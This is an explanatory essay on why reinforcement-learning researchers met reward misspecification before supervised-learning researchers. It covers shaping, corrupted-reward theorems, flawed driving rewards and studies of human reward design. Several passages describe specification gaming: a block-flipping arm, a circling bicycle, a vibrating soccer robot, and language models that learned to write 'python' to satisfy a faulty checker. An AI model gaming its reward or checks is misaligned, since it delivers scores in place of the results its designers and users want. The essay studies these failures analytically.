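# Why reinforcement-learning researchers met reward misspecification earlier than supervised-learning researchers

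## Labels, rewards and how an error in each is found

Reward misspecification is a gap between the score a machine-learning system learns to raise and the result its designers want. The term comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by letting it act and strengthening the behavior that earns more reward. The reward is a number calculated from what happened by a reward function, usually a piece of code. If the function gives a high reward to useless behavior, training tends to produce a system that is good at that behavior. RL researchers have reported such systems since at least the 1990s.

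Most machine learning has been supervised. People assemble a fixed set of examples, attach the correct answer (the label) to each, and train a model to reproduce the answers. Next-word prediction, the first stage in building a language model, is a form of supervised learning in which the label is the word that came next in the text. In their daily work, researchers who trained classifiers and language models this way rarely saw failures like those in RL until they too began to optimize scores, although their objectives could also be wrong. Any gap between what a training objective scores highly and what its designers want is called objective misspecification, and reward misspecification is the case where the objective is a reward.

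Explaining why reinforcement-learning researchers met reward misspecification first requires separate answers about how often the failure occurred, how visible it was and what researchers called it, because "met" could refer to any of these. A common failure can go unnoticed, and a visible one can have a name that hides its similarity to other failures. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues call this specification gaming, which means behavior that scores highly on the stated objective without doing what the designers intended. Other researchers call it "reward hacking". But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a researcher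 who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximize a given score may count the flip as a success.

### Two objectives

Reading printed characters is an everyday case of supervised learning. People do it easily but cannot say exactly how, so they supply examples, each an image together with the character it shows. *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (Barto and Dietterich, 2004) illustrates RL with a person who has a mobile phone in an area of poor coverage and walks about watching the signal indicator. Each reading shows how good the present spot is, but not where to go or even which way to step next, so the person has to move around to learn more.

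The two objectives look different on paper as well. For supervised learning, write x for an input (the image) and y for its label (the character). D(x) is the probability that the input x turns up. The model is h, its answer is h(x), and L(y, h(x)) is the loss, a number for how far the answer lies from the label. In classification the loss is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Supervised learning looks for the model h that makes this sum as small as possible:

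Σₓ D(x) · L(y, h(x))

The sign Σₓ means "add up over every possible x". Nobody knows D exactly, so a learning algorithm uses the average loss on the training examples, which estimates the sum reasonably well if the examples are plentiful and typical.

RL needs a few more symbols, because actions have consequences that unfold over time. The policy, π, is the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions. At step t the world is in a state sₜ, the system takes an action aₜ, and the world passes to the next state, sₜ₊₁. The reward function R gives a number to each such step. A whole run from start to finish is a trajectory, τ, and the sum of its rewards is the return, G(τ). Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the objective, for tasks that come to an end, as the largest possible value of

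J(π) = E[G(τ)], where G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here J(π) is the policy's score, and E is the average over the trajectories that π produces from the task's starting states.

The supervised objective averages over D, which is fixed before training starts and does not depend on the choice of h. For example, changing a character reader does not make easy letters more common in D. The RL objective averages over trajectories that the policy itself produces, so changing the policy also changes which situations are included in the average.

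In the phone example, let the reward R(x) be the signal at location x, and let x\* be the best location. Someone drawing a coverage map has to be roughly right everywhere, especially where people often stand, but a caller needs only one good spot. Barto and Dietterich note that an estimate of R could be very poor over most of the map and still be useful for finding x\*, as long as its highest point is in the right place. Misspecified rewards can have the opposite problem, because an estimate that is nearly perfect over the whole map can still send every caller to a dead spot if it rates that spot highest.

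### What a single mistake does

The supervised sum weights each error, including one learned from a wrong label, by its frequency D(x). If one image in a thousand has the wrong label and the model learns to repeat the mistake, it gives a wrong answer on one image in a thousand. Scattered mistakes often do less harm, because correct labels on similar images outweigh them.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) showed that correct labels can outweigh a much larger number of random ones. The experiments added randomly labeled copies of images to standard datasets. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, a network still classified more than 90% of test images correctly after training on 100 randomly labeled images for every clean one. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small photographs, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels per clean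 one. Skewing the wrong labels toward particular classes made little difference as long as the correct label remained the most common by a small margin. This result applies when errors do not depend on the individual image. As the noise rose, networks also needed more clean examples to reach the same accuracy.

A reward can contain a mistake of similar size. For example, a scoring rule might give 999 of 1,000 equally common outcomes their correct values, all between 0 and 1. The remaining outcome is worthless, but the rule mistakenly gives it 10.

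A predictor that learns this rule, including the mistake, is wrong in 0.1% of cases. The average score of outcomes drawn at random is too high by 0.01, since the false 10 has a weight of one in a thousand. An optimizer that has found the wrongly scored outcome chooses it every time because 10 is higher than any correct score, even though the outcome's true value is zero.

The system does have to find the wrongly scored outcome. If each try picks one of the 1,000 outcomes at random, the chance of finding it at least once in n tries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10% for 100 tries, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. A designer who runs the system for 100 tries will most likely see sensible behavior and conclude that the scoring rule is sound. Running it for 5,000 tries leaves the rule unchanged but increases the optimization pressure, meaning how hard and how widely training searches for higher scores.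 Krakovna and colleagues likewise note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one misses, so the poorer one ends up closer to what the designer wanted.

Because real RL does not pick at random, it can find a mistaken outcome later or sooner than the formula suggests. If the outcome takes a long and exact sequence of actions, RL may never find it, even in millions of tries. RL will find an outcome much sooner than the formula suggests when scores rise slightly along the way, because each improvement leads toward the next.

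The size of the error hardly matters either. If the false score is 1.1 instead of 10, the average score of random outcomes moves by about a tenth of one percentage point, which few people would notice. The optimizer behaves exactly as before, because the false score is still higher than the best correct one.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues formalised this reasoning as theorems in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They measure regret, the true reward that a system loses compared with one that knew the true rewards from the start. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that two falsely scored states can be enough to push the regret per step to 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might carry a false score. For 1,000 such states, that is 0.999 out of a possible 1. This can happen when a nearly worthless state gets the highest score and the best state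 is scored as worthless. The theorem concerns the worst case, but it holds even when the system can reach any state and stay there, and most states have decent true rewards.

Everitt and colleagues argue that a system in ordinary RL learns the reward of a state only by being in that state, so no observation made elsewhere can contradict a false high score. In supervised learning, by contrast, correctly labeled digits contradict the label of a similar digit that is mislabeled. Everitt and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward to expect from each action, in a small grid with one falsely scored tile and one good one. After a million steps, the average observed reward was 0.92, but the average true reward was below 0.01.

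A system can limit the damage from an error by searching less hard, for example by choosing at random among all states that score above some threshold instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose the true values of the 1,000 outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. About 32 outcomes, including the false one, then score 0.968 or more. A random choice from that group picks the false one about once in 32 times and otherwise gets at least 0.968. The average loss is therefore at most about 0.06, whereas a strict maximizer loses nearly everything from the same error.

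### Errors that a policy can reproduce

Experiments on language models show that RL, like supervised learning, can tolerate errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models by RL on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that rewarded correct answers, and then deliberately introduced errors into the checker. One model, from the Qwen family, got 20.6% of the sums right before training and 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When the checker also accepted half of all wrong answers, at random, the model still reached 82.2%, a tolerance for error as great as any in the digit experiments.

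When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, well below where the model had started. The trained model wrote Python-like code and then an arbitrary number. A policy can learn a rule tied to a word, but it can't learn anything from random acceptance, which rewards every behavior equally often.

The same experiments show that such a flaw can easily stay harmless. When the "python" rule applied only half the time, the model did not exploit it, and training went almost as if the checker were correct. A different Qwen model, already tuned to follow instructions, never produced the word during training and learned much as it would have with a correct checker. Egashira and colleagues also tried many three-word phrases as triggers, and those that were rare at first and tended to accompany wrong answers became even rarer during training.

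*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from 58 studies of faulty reward programs for language models. The harm depends less on how often the program errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Random errors mostly slow learning, although with a fixed training budget they can also lower the final accuracy. The evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests, because 44 of the 46 that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Still, it is consistent with the calculation with the 1,000 outcomes and the theorems about false scores, neither of which involves language.

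Supervised models also learn patterned errors. If the people labeling characters mark every blurred O as a Q, the model will learn to do the same. A pattern can also be true of the data but useless for the intended task. If every Q in the collection, and no other letter, came from a scanner that left a gray margin, the margin would predict the label perfectly. A feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no connection to the intended task is called a shortcut. A supervised model doesn't choose its examples, so it can't seek out more images with gray margins. But if the test set came from the same scanners, predictions based on the margin would be scored as correct.

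### When the reward is itself a prediction

Systems that learn their reward from examples combine supervised and reinforcement learning. Writing a reward function for a vague goal is hard, so researchers often collect people's judgments and train a reward model to predict them. This step is supervised learning, so researchers can test the reward model as they would any other predictor. They then use the model's output as the reward, which the policy is trained to maximize.

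*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows mathematically that, for any given data distribution, a reward model with low enough expected test error leads to low regret even in the worst case. Low regret means that a policy that optimizes the model will do nearly as well as possible by the true reward. But for any fixed level of test error, however strict, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can meet it and still lead to a policy with high regret. The paper calls this an error-regret mismatch. It arises mainly because optimization moves the policy away from the situations that the test data covered.

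Wide coverage makes a low test error more informative, but the error must be lower still to rule out a mistake about an outcome that rarely appears in the test data. If a test covers 1,000 equally common outcomes, wrongly giving a worthless one a score of 1 adds 0.001 to the average error, so an average error below 0.001 rules out that mistake. If the same outcome makes up only one in a million test cases, the average error would have to be below 0.000001, a thousand times smaller, to rule it out.

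One common safeguard penalizes the policy for straying too far from its earlier behavior. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that similar problems persist even with this penalty. It takes experiments to determine how far real language models have strayed from their reward models, a failure known as over-optimization.

### Four candidate explanations

The arithmetic shows how the same flaw can be negligible in one setting and ruinous in another. It does not show that this is why RL researchers noticed such flaws earlier. Four explanations are worth testing against the historical cases:

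1. The policy produces its own data.
2. Designers write the reward by hand.
3. People can watch the failure happen.
4. In supervised learning, the test score shares the flaw of the training objective.

One possible cause is that an RL policy generates its own data. As argued above, a system that chooses its situations will gather in those that score higher than they should. *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, published on Interconnects, describes supervised learning as having "a closed and stationary dataset" and RL as having "an open and dynamic dataset". If this is the main cause, researchers from a supervised background should run into reward misspecification soon after they start to optimize a score over their own models' output.

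A more ordinary cause may be that reward functions are hard to write by hand. A labeler judges one case at a time, but someone who writes a reward function has to anticipate every case, including ones that have never occurred. For the Lego task, a fuller rule would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are easy to forget because a person wouldn't think of flipping the block. Designers also tend to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Many add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, which can change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues found little published guidance for designers; the standard RL textbook has four paragraphs on designing a reward when there is no known measure of performance. If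 this explanation is right, supervised learning should have had the same trouble wherever someone chose a convenient target in place of the real one, even with no policy or trajectory involved.

Anyone who sees the robot arm flip the block knows within seconds that something is wrong, and a short clip will convince someone who knows nothing about the system. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming. A classifier that relies on a gray margin gives mostly correct answers and has no visible behavior to film. If this difference in visibility is the main reason reinforcement-learning researchers met the problem earlier, supervised systems may have failed just as often without anyone collecting the cases.

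However, a system's behavior can mislead researchers about whether its reward is at fault. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a classroom exercise in which a system learns to cross a five-by-five grid to a goal worth 10 points. Falling into a pit ends the run and normally loses the system 10 points. When students change that to a gain of 5, the system starts going into the pit because it hasn't explored enough to discover that the goal is still the better choice. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%, so from the starting square the pit is worth about 4.0 and the goal, though farther away, about 6.4. At a gain of 20, the system behaves the same way, but the pit is then the best choice and the reward is at fault. Researchers can only tell these cases apart by comparing the system's behavior with the best available policy, so some of the failures that RL researchers attributed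 to their rewards may have been failures of search.

The last explanation is that the usual test in supervised learning does not expose errors in the data. Barto and Dietterich define the aim of supervised learning as predicting the outputs for new inputs from the same distribution D. In practice, researchers usually set aside part of their collection and test on that. This part contains the same blurred O's with the same wrong labels, and the same gray margins, so a model that has learned the flaw scores better than one that has not.

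The weak point in that argument is that RL researchers also report the score they trained on. In the grid with the false tile, a chart of observed reward would have shown a good score, 0.92, and no sign of the error. A shared flaw can therefore explain the difference only if RL researchers had a second source of evidence, probably that they could watch what the system was doing. If so, the third and fourth explanations may well be the same.

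The other two explanations, a designer's mistake and a learner that produces its own data, can be separated in cases where only one applies. When a medical model learns a badly chosen target from fixed records, the designer made a mistake, but the model didn't produce its own data. A language model trained against a learned reward does produce its own data, but nobody wrote its reward by hand.

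## The bicycle that rode in circles, 1998

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set out to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal, using Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning. They point out that the second task is harder than it looks because the agent has to balance and head for a particular place at the same time.

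The obvious reward for the second task, given only for reaching the goal, would leave training with nothing to reinforce, because a policy that starts out acting more or less at random falls over long before it gets there. Randløv and Alstrøm turned to shaping, an idea that RL researchers had recently taken from behavioral psychology. Animal trainers use shaping to teach a difficult trick by first rewarding rough approximations of it. Likewise, the bicycle would receive some reward for riding toward the goal, well before it could get there.

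Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm on their first experiments. They rewarded riding toward the goal but did not punish riding away from it, and the bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote. The bicycle collected reward on the part of each lap that led toward the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

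Suppose the rule gave one point per meter of approach, with no penalty for moving away. If the goal is far away, riding a circle with a radius of 20 meters brings the bicycle about 40 meters closer and then takes it 40 meters back, which earns about 40 points a lap. A circle with a radius of 50 meters earns about 100. The bicycle gets about a third of a point for each meter it rides in a circle of either size, compared with a full point for each meter ridden straight at the goal. On these assumptions, riding straight would have earned the flawed reward faster, so a failure of search may have played some part in the circling, as it did with the pit in the classroom grid. But the bicycle can keep earning points indefinitely by circling, whereas the straight ride ends at the goal.

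*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a second case, a soccer-playing robot, which it credits to David Andre and Astro Teller, who built soccer programs. The robot earned a reward for touching the ball, a sensible hint for a beginner, since a player who never reaches the ball can't score. It learned to go up to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as often as possible.

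### One step forward, one step back

Klassen reduces the bicycle's problem to a row of four positions with the goal just beyond the last. Each step forward or back subtracts 1 point, except the step into the goal, which adds 100. The shortest route from the first position takes three steps to the last position and a fourth into the goal, for a total of 97. Any detour lowers the total, so the best policy is to go straight to the goal.

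If we add 3 points for each ordinary step forward, as encouragement, a forward step earns −1 + 3 = +2 and a backward step still earns −1. One step forward and one step back then earn a total of +1 and return the bicycle to where it began.

| Rule | Step forward | Step back | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| +3 for each step forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| +3 forward, −3 back | +2 | −4 | −2 |

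With the encouragement, the direct route is worth 106 points. A bicycle that makes one round trip first gets 107, and one that makes fifty gets 156. Each additional round trip adds a point, so the bicycle can always increase its total by making one more before reaching the goal. After 107 round trips, it has more points than the direct route offers, without ever arriving. Making the goal worth a million points would not help, because another round trip would still add a point.

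A smaller bonus would have been harmless in this row. A round trip takes two steps and loses 2 points, so with a bonus of 1.5 the bicycle would lose half a point each time it circled. Whether the flaw matters also depends on a setting outside the reward function, the discount factor γ, which multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. The arithmetic above uses γ = 1, so delay does not reduce a reward's value. With the original bonus and γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth about 51 points from the first position and the direct route about 103, so the best policy is to go to the goal. At γ = 0.999, the direct route is worth about 106 points, but circling is worth about 501. A designer could test this reward function at γ = 0.99, find nothing wrong, and then see the bicycle learn to circle after raising γ to 0.999.

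### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Charging 3 points for each backward step, as in the last row of the table, restores the original cost of a round trip. Ng and colleagues turned this repair into a general method. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher where the prospects look better. In Klassen's row the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. When delay costs nothing, the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the difference in potential:

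F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential works much like altitude. A hiker who ends the day back at the same hut has gone down exactly as far as up, whatever the route. For a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In the sum, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the run is a loop, it starts and ends in the same state, so the sum is zero. If the bicycle had been rewarded for moving toward the goal and penalized equally for moving away, the rewards and penalties would have canceled over each lap.

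When delay does cost something, the formula needs one change:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without the γ, a loop can still produce a small net gain, because the reward comes first and the later loss is discounted. Take γ = 0.95 and the first two positions in the row, with potentials of 0 and 3. Under the simple difference, the step forward adds 3 and the step back subtracts 3. The step back comes one step later, so its loss is discounted to 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, which leaves a net gain of 0.15 before the penalty for the steps themselves. With the γ in place, the step forward gives 0.95 × 3 − 0 = 2.85. The step back gives 0.95 × 0 − 3 = −3, which is discounted to −2.85, so the two cancel.

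Over a run of n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks toward zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy that starts there gets the same addition to its score, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

By the 1999 theorem, which covers every state, a policy is optimal with the extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. Klassen's version of the proof uses the value of each action, meaning the most reward a system can expect after taking it. Potential-based shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change. Klassen notes that the same subtraction works for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

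When γ = 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state that it cannot leave and that gives no more reward, and that this state have a potential of zero. The row of four positions illustrates the cancellation but does not meet the first condition, because a bicycle can go back and forth there forever.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to a reward function that does not have this form, apart from rescaling the rewards, may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Some other bonuses are still harmless. The bonus of 1.5 does no harm in the row, but a designer has to know the penalty for each step to see that, whereas a designer who uses a potential doesn't have to check.

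Choosing a good potential takes some knowledge of the task. Klassen points out that the ideal Φ(s) is the largest total reward obtainable from s, which would make learning easy. A designer who knew that number for every state would hardly need to train anything, but a rough estimate can work. Ng and colleagues tried this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent lost 1 point per step, and each move worked 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. For the potential, they divided the number of squares left to the goal by 0.8 and made the result negative, so a position ten squares away had a potential of −12.5. They also tested a potential of half that value.

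In a harder version, the system had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential started at −0.9t, where t is a rough count of the steps needed to go straight to the goal, and rose by 0.2t with each flag. Collecting a flag therefore brought an immediate reward, as touching the ball did for the soccer robot, but the system could not earn it repeatedly. Ng and colleagues report that potentials of these kinds can shorten learning substantially.

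### The reward the theorem starts from

The theorem guarantees that the original reward function and the shaped one have the same optimal policies, but it assumes that the original is right. If the makers of the soccer robot had used touches of the ball as their only measure of good play, the best policy would have been to vibrate, and no added potential would have changed that.

A potential does little to specify the goal. Suppose that γ = 1, the potential is minus the distance to the goal in meters, and every run ends in a final state with a potential of zero, whether the bicycle arrives or falls over. The extra rewards on a run that starts 500 meters from the goal then add up to 0 − (−500) = 500, even if the bicycle falls over at once. Only the original reward can distinguish falling over from arriving, and if it doesn't, shaping cannot make up for it. This was not a great obstacle for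 the bicycle, because arriving at a place is easy to define.

Wiewiora (2011) further clarifies the limits of potential-based rewards. Q-learning and similar methods need starting values for their estimates of reward. Wiewiora proves that a system that uses the potentials as its starting values makes the same updates throughout learning as one that starts without them and receives potential-based rewards. In these methods, then, the potential amounts to a first guess about where reward lies. A good guess saves time, so a bad guess can slow learning, because the system must unlearn it before finding the optimal policy, which the added rewards leave unchanged.

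Andre and Teller took a different approach with the team they entered in the 1998 simulator league of RoboCup, a robot soccer competition. They evolved the players' programs instead of using RL, but they needed hints for the same reason as Randløv and Alstrøm. *Evolving Team Darwin United* calls scoring even one goal by chance "a needle in a haystack search problem". They therefore scored each team on a list of achievements, from getting near the ball and kicking it to scoring goals and winning. They scaled the list so that each item counted for more than all the earlier ones combined. Closeness to the ball could change a score by a thousandth at most, kicking by a hundredth, and the position of the ball on the field by a tenth. Once a team could score goals, the hints made almost no difference to its score.

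This works because the reward from each hint is capped. In the row of positions, the bonus was small compared with the 100 points for the goal, but the bicycle could collect it without limit. Andre and Teller also gave full credit for kicking only to players who repeatedly saw the ball roll at least far enough to be just out of kicking range. A player that vibrated against the ball would not have met that condition. They don't mention the vibrating robot in the paper, so it's unclear whether the rule was a response to it.

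Careless shaping continued after the theorem. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a robotics study from 2023, found that most tests of potential-based shaping had used grids and other small systems, while robotics researchers had mainly kept to ordinary shaping. This may be partly because advice such as "keep the ball close" is easier to write as a bonus than as a potential for every state. Knox and colleagues found flaws in reward functions almost everywhere in published work on self-driving cars.

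### A well-known bug

Randløv and Alstrøm mention the circling bicycle only briefly in the original paper, as something that happened in their first experiments. They changed the reward and carried on, and their abstract reports a solved problem without mentioning the circling. A year later, Ng and colleagues referred in their abstract to "some well-known 'bugs' in reward shaping procedures".

The word implies a programming error that a competent person can find and fix. The remedy was also technical, a rule for writing extra rewards that would speed up learning without side effects. In 1999 Ng and colleagues were concerned with training systems faster and drew no warning about AI from the failure, although Stuart Russell, the third author, later became known for warning about machines with the wrong objectives.

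The phrase "well-known" is good evidence that RL researchers could see these failures and talked about them, but weaker evidence that the failures were common. People are more likely to repeat a story about a robot that vibrates against a soccer ball than one about a shaping reward that worked as planned.

### Why one experiment was enough

The bicycle's failure appeared without anyone looking for it, partly because the flaw was easy for a learning system to find. A bicycle that is learning to steer will drift away from the goal and back again by accident. Each return earned reward, so training strengthened whatever had led to it. Some other loopholes depend on a long and exact sequence of actions, and RL can miss them for millions of tries.

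Checking individual steps, the way supervised learning does, would probably have missed the problem. In the row of positions, the flawed rule correctly scores every step forward higher than every step back. Someone could label a thousand steps as good or bad and find no disagreement with the rule. In the earlier example of 1,000 outcomes, by contrast, one score was plainly false. The bicycle's reward was wrong only when added up over a loop of forward and backward steps, and a fixed set of separately labeled steps contains no such sums.

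As in the grid with the false tile, the total reward would not have revealed the problem. But Randløv and Alstrøm knew which place the bicycle was supposed to reach, and anyone who followed its path could see that it was not getting there. They had also written the reward, so they could connect the circles with the missing penalty. Because the bicycle was simulated, they could correct the rule and train it again without anyone having been hurt or misled.

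## Reward functions for self-driving cars

Finding out how often designers write flawed rewards requires examining rewards that seemed to work, not just stories of failure like that of the circling bicycle. Knox and colleagues did this for self-driving cars. Driving has no natural score, so a reward function has to combine several goals into one number: reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, obeying the law, saving time and fuel, and not frightening the passengers.

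Knox and colleagues collected all the papers they could find on RL for driving that had already appeared at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, 13 in total. They added six from respected venues that specialize in driving, then arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for close study. Only one paper fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run, so they had to write to the authors about most of the ten.

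### A crash worth 501 points

One of the ten papers introduced CARLA, a driving simulator that four of the other nine also used. Its reward for each step is

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Each Δ is a change since the previous step. The variable d is the distance covered toward the goal in meters, v is the speed in km/h, and c is collision damage, which Knox and colleagues take to run from 0 to 1. The variables s and o are the shares of the car that overlap the sidewalk and the other lane, respectively.

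Under this rule, driving away from the goal loses as many points as driving back earns, so a car, unlike the bicycle, gains nothing by going in circles. To look for other flaws, Knox and colleagues added up the rewards for three drives on a 1 km route. They assumed a speed of 60 km/h and a crash that destroys the car in the wrong lane.

| Drive | Distance | Speed | Damage | Wrong lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
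| Reaches the goal | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crashes halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A car that destroys itself halfway through its route gets 501 points more than one that never starts. The damage lowers its reward by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimeter of progress would. A car that brakes halfway and stays there safely gets 500 points, one fewer than the wrecked car, because it loses the 3 points for speed when it slows down.

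A crash does have a price, since it ends the run and forfeits the other 500 points. The best possible policy under this reward still reaches the goal without crashing. The flaw matters for a car that cannot yet drive perfectly and has to trade risk against caution. Suppose a car completes N trips for every crash, and a crash costs C points. Driving and staying parked are then equally good when

N × 1,003 + 501 − C = 0

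For a car that always crashes (N = 0), parking is the better choice only if the crash penalty exceeds 501 points, about 25 million times the penalty in the CARLA reward. To make parking better for any car that completes fewer than 2,000 trips per crash, the penalty must be about 2 million points.

Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to compare the crash with staying parked, and the crash scored higher in seven of them. One of the seven was about a racing video game, where Knox and colleagues agree that real safety standards do not apply. For the two rewards that scored parking higher, they calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored worse than parking. Under the stricter one, driving scores higher as long as the car completes about 25 trips for each crash. The trips in that paper are only 40 meters long, so this allows roughly one collision per kilometer. Knox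 and colleagues estimate that drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often.

One argument for a low crash penalty is that a beginner that loses millions of points in every crash may learn never to move, and so get no practice. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they would handle it by starting from a better policy, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. In both cases the designer still has to decide what the proper value is, and can't do that just by finding a penalty that keeps a beginner moving.

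### What trial and error removes

These comparisons are two of the eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues propose for any reward function. Failing one of the first four shows a flaw, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

| Sanity check | Driving papers with the problem |
|---|---|
| Rewards a way of driving instead of a result (shaping) | 13 of 19 |
| Ranks two drives in an order people would reject | 7 of 9 |
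| Accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Has a loophole that a trained policy found | One mild case |
| Omits a result that matters | No count |
| Counts the same result twice | No count |
| Designers tuned the reward by trial and error | 8 of 8 who replied |
| Paper describes the task incompletely | 9 of 10 |

The 13 papers that used reward shaping gave rewards for habits such as keeping to the center of the lane, passing other cars or steering straight. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separated the shaping rewards from the real goal or discussed whether shaping changed the best policy, although potential-based shaping was by then about 20 years old. Only the paper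 on the racing game discussed a side effect. Its reward favored the center of the track, so the car stayed there even when another line would have been better.

All eight author teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues wrote the reward as a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive and adjusted the sum until they liked the result. Knox and colleagues suspect that this trial and error is why they found no spectacular loopholes in the published rewards. A designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward before publishing it.

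Designing rewards by trial and error removes the failures that people can see and leaves the others in place. A collision penalty that is millions of times too small is hard to recognize by watching, because a car that crashes too often may simply not have learned to drive yet. Most of the eight papers that used reward shaping made this harder to judge by comparing policies on measures other than total reward, which only three reported. Flawed rewards were common in this field, but most were revealed only by calculation. That counts against the idea that RL researchers noticed misspecification simply because they could watch their systems.

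Knox and colleagues did not retrain any cars with better rewards, so they cannot say how many crashes the flaws in the existing rewards caused. Driving is also unusually hard to score. Even a careful designer might measure progress as the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway would then get the same average score as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second.

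### Good steps that add up to a bad total

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested whether people do better on a much simpler task. They first surveyed 24 experienced RL practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then gave 30 people with RL experience, from four US research universities, an hour to train an agent in a small grid. Booth and colleagues call these participants "experts", but seventeen were doctoral students and seven were undergraduates, so the word overstates some participants' expertise.

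The grid has food in one corner and water in another, and the agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry except just after eating, and it cannot eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. Each participant had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple reward function gives 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Nevertheless, 97% of the participants used a shaped reward.

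Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward directly, without RL, so poor search cannot explain these failures, though it may have contributed to the bicycle's circling. The standard was strict, since a reward had to work for every placement of the food and water. Eleven of the 16 failing rewards worked when the two were in neighboring corners.

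In a study by Booth and colleagues, one participant explained their choice of rewards by ranking the situations. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1, and being both is worst, so it gets −1. Being free of thirst seemed better to the participant than being free of hunger, so "hungry but not thirsty" got 0.3 and "thirsty but not hungry" got −0.35. Although each number looks reasonable, Booth and colleagues found that the best policy for this reward is to drink forever, because an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.3 again and again.

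A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance in the smaller of the two grids that Booth and colleagues used. On a lucky trip, the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty and collects 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points on the way. It then eats for about ten steps, the average time before thirst returns, and collects 10 points. It loses 9 points walking back hungry and thirsty. The whole trip takes 28 steps and earns 3.7 points, whereas staying at the water for 28 steps without thirst earns 8.4. The agent has only a 39% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty, and it scores lower on the other trips.

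Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants reasoned by ranking situations from better to worse. An RL algorithm adds up rewards over a whole run, so a small reward that the agent can collect at every step may outweigh a large one that takes effort to reach. Only 30% of the participants mentioned this total. One of them explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water. Yet the reward function that Booth and colleagues report for this participant gives 0.5 for that situation, and it fails when the food and water are far apart.

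Someone labeling examples for supervised learning can safely judge each case by itself. Here, as with the bicycle, the flaw is in the total reward, so judging each case separately can miss it.

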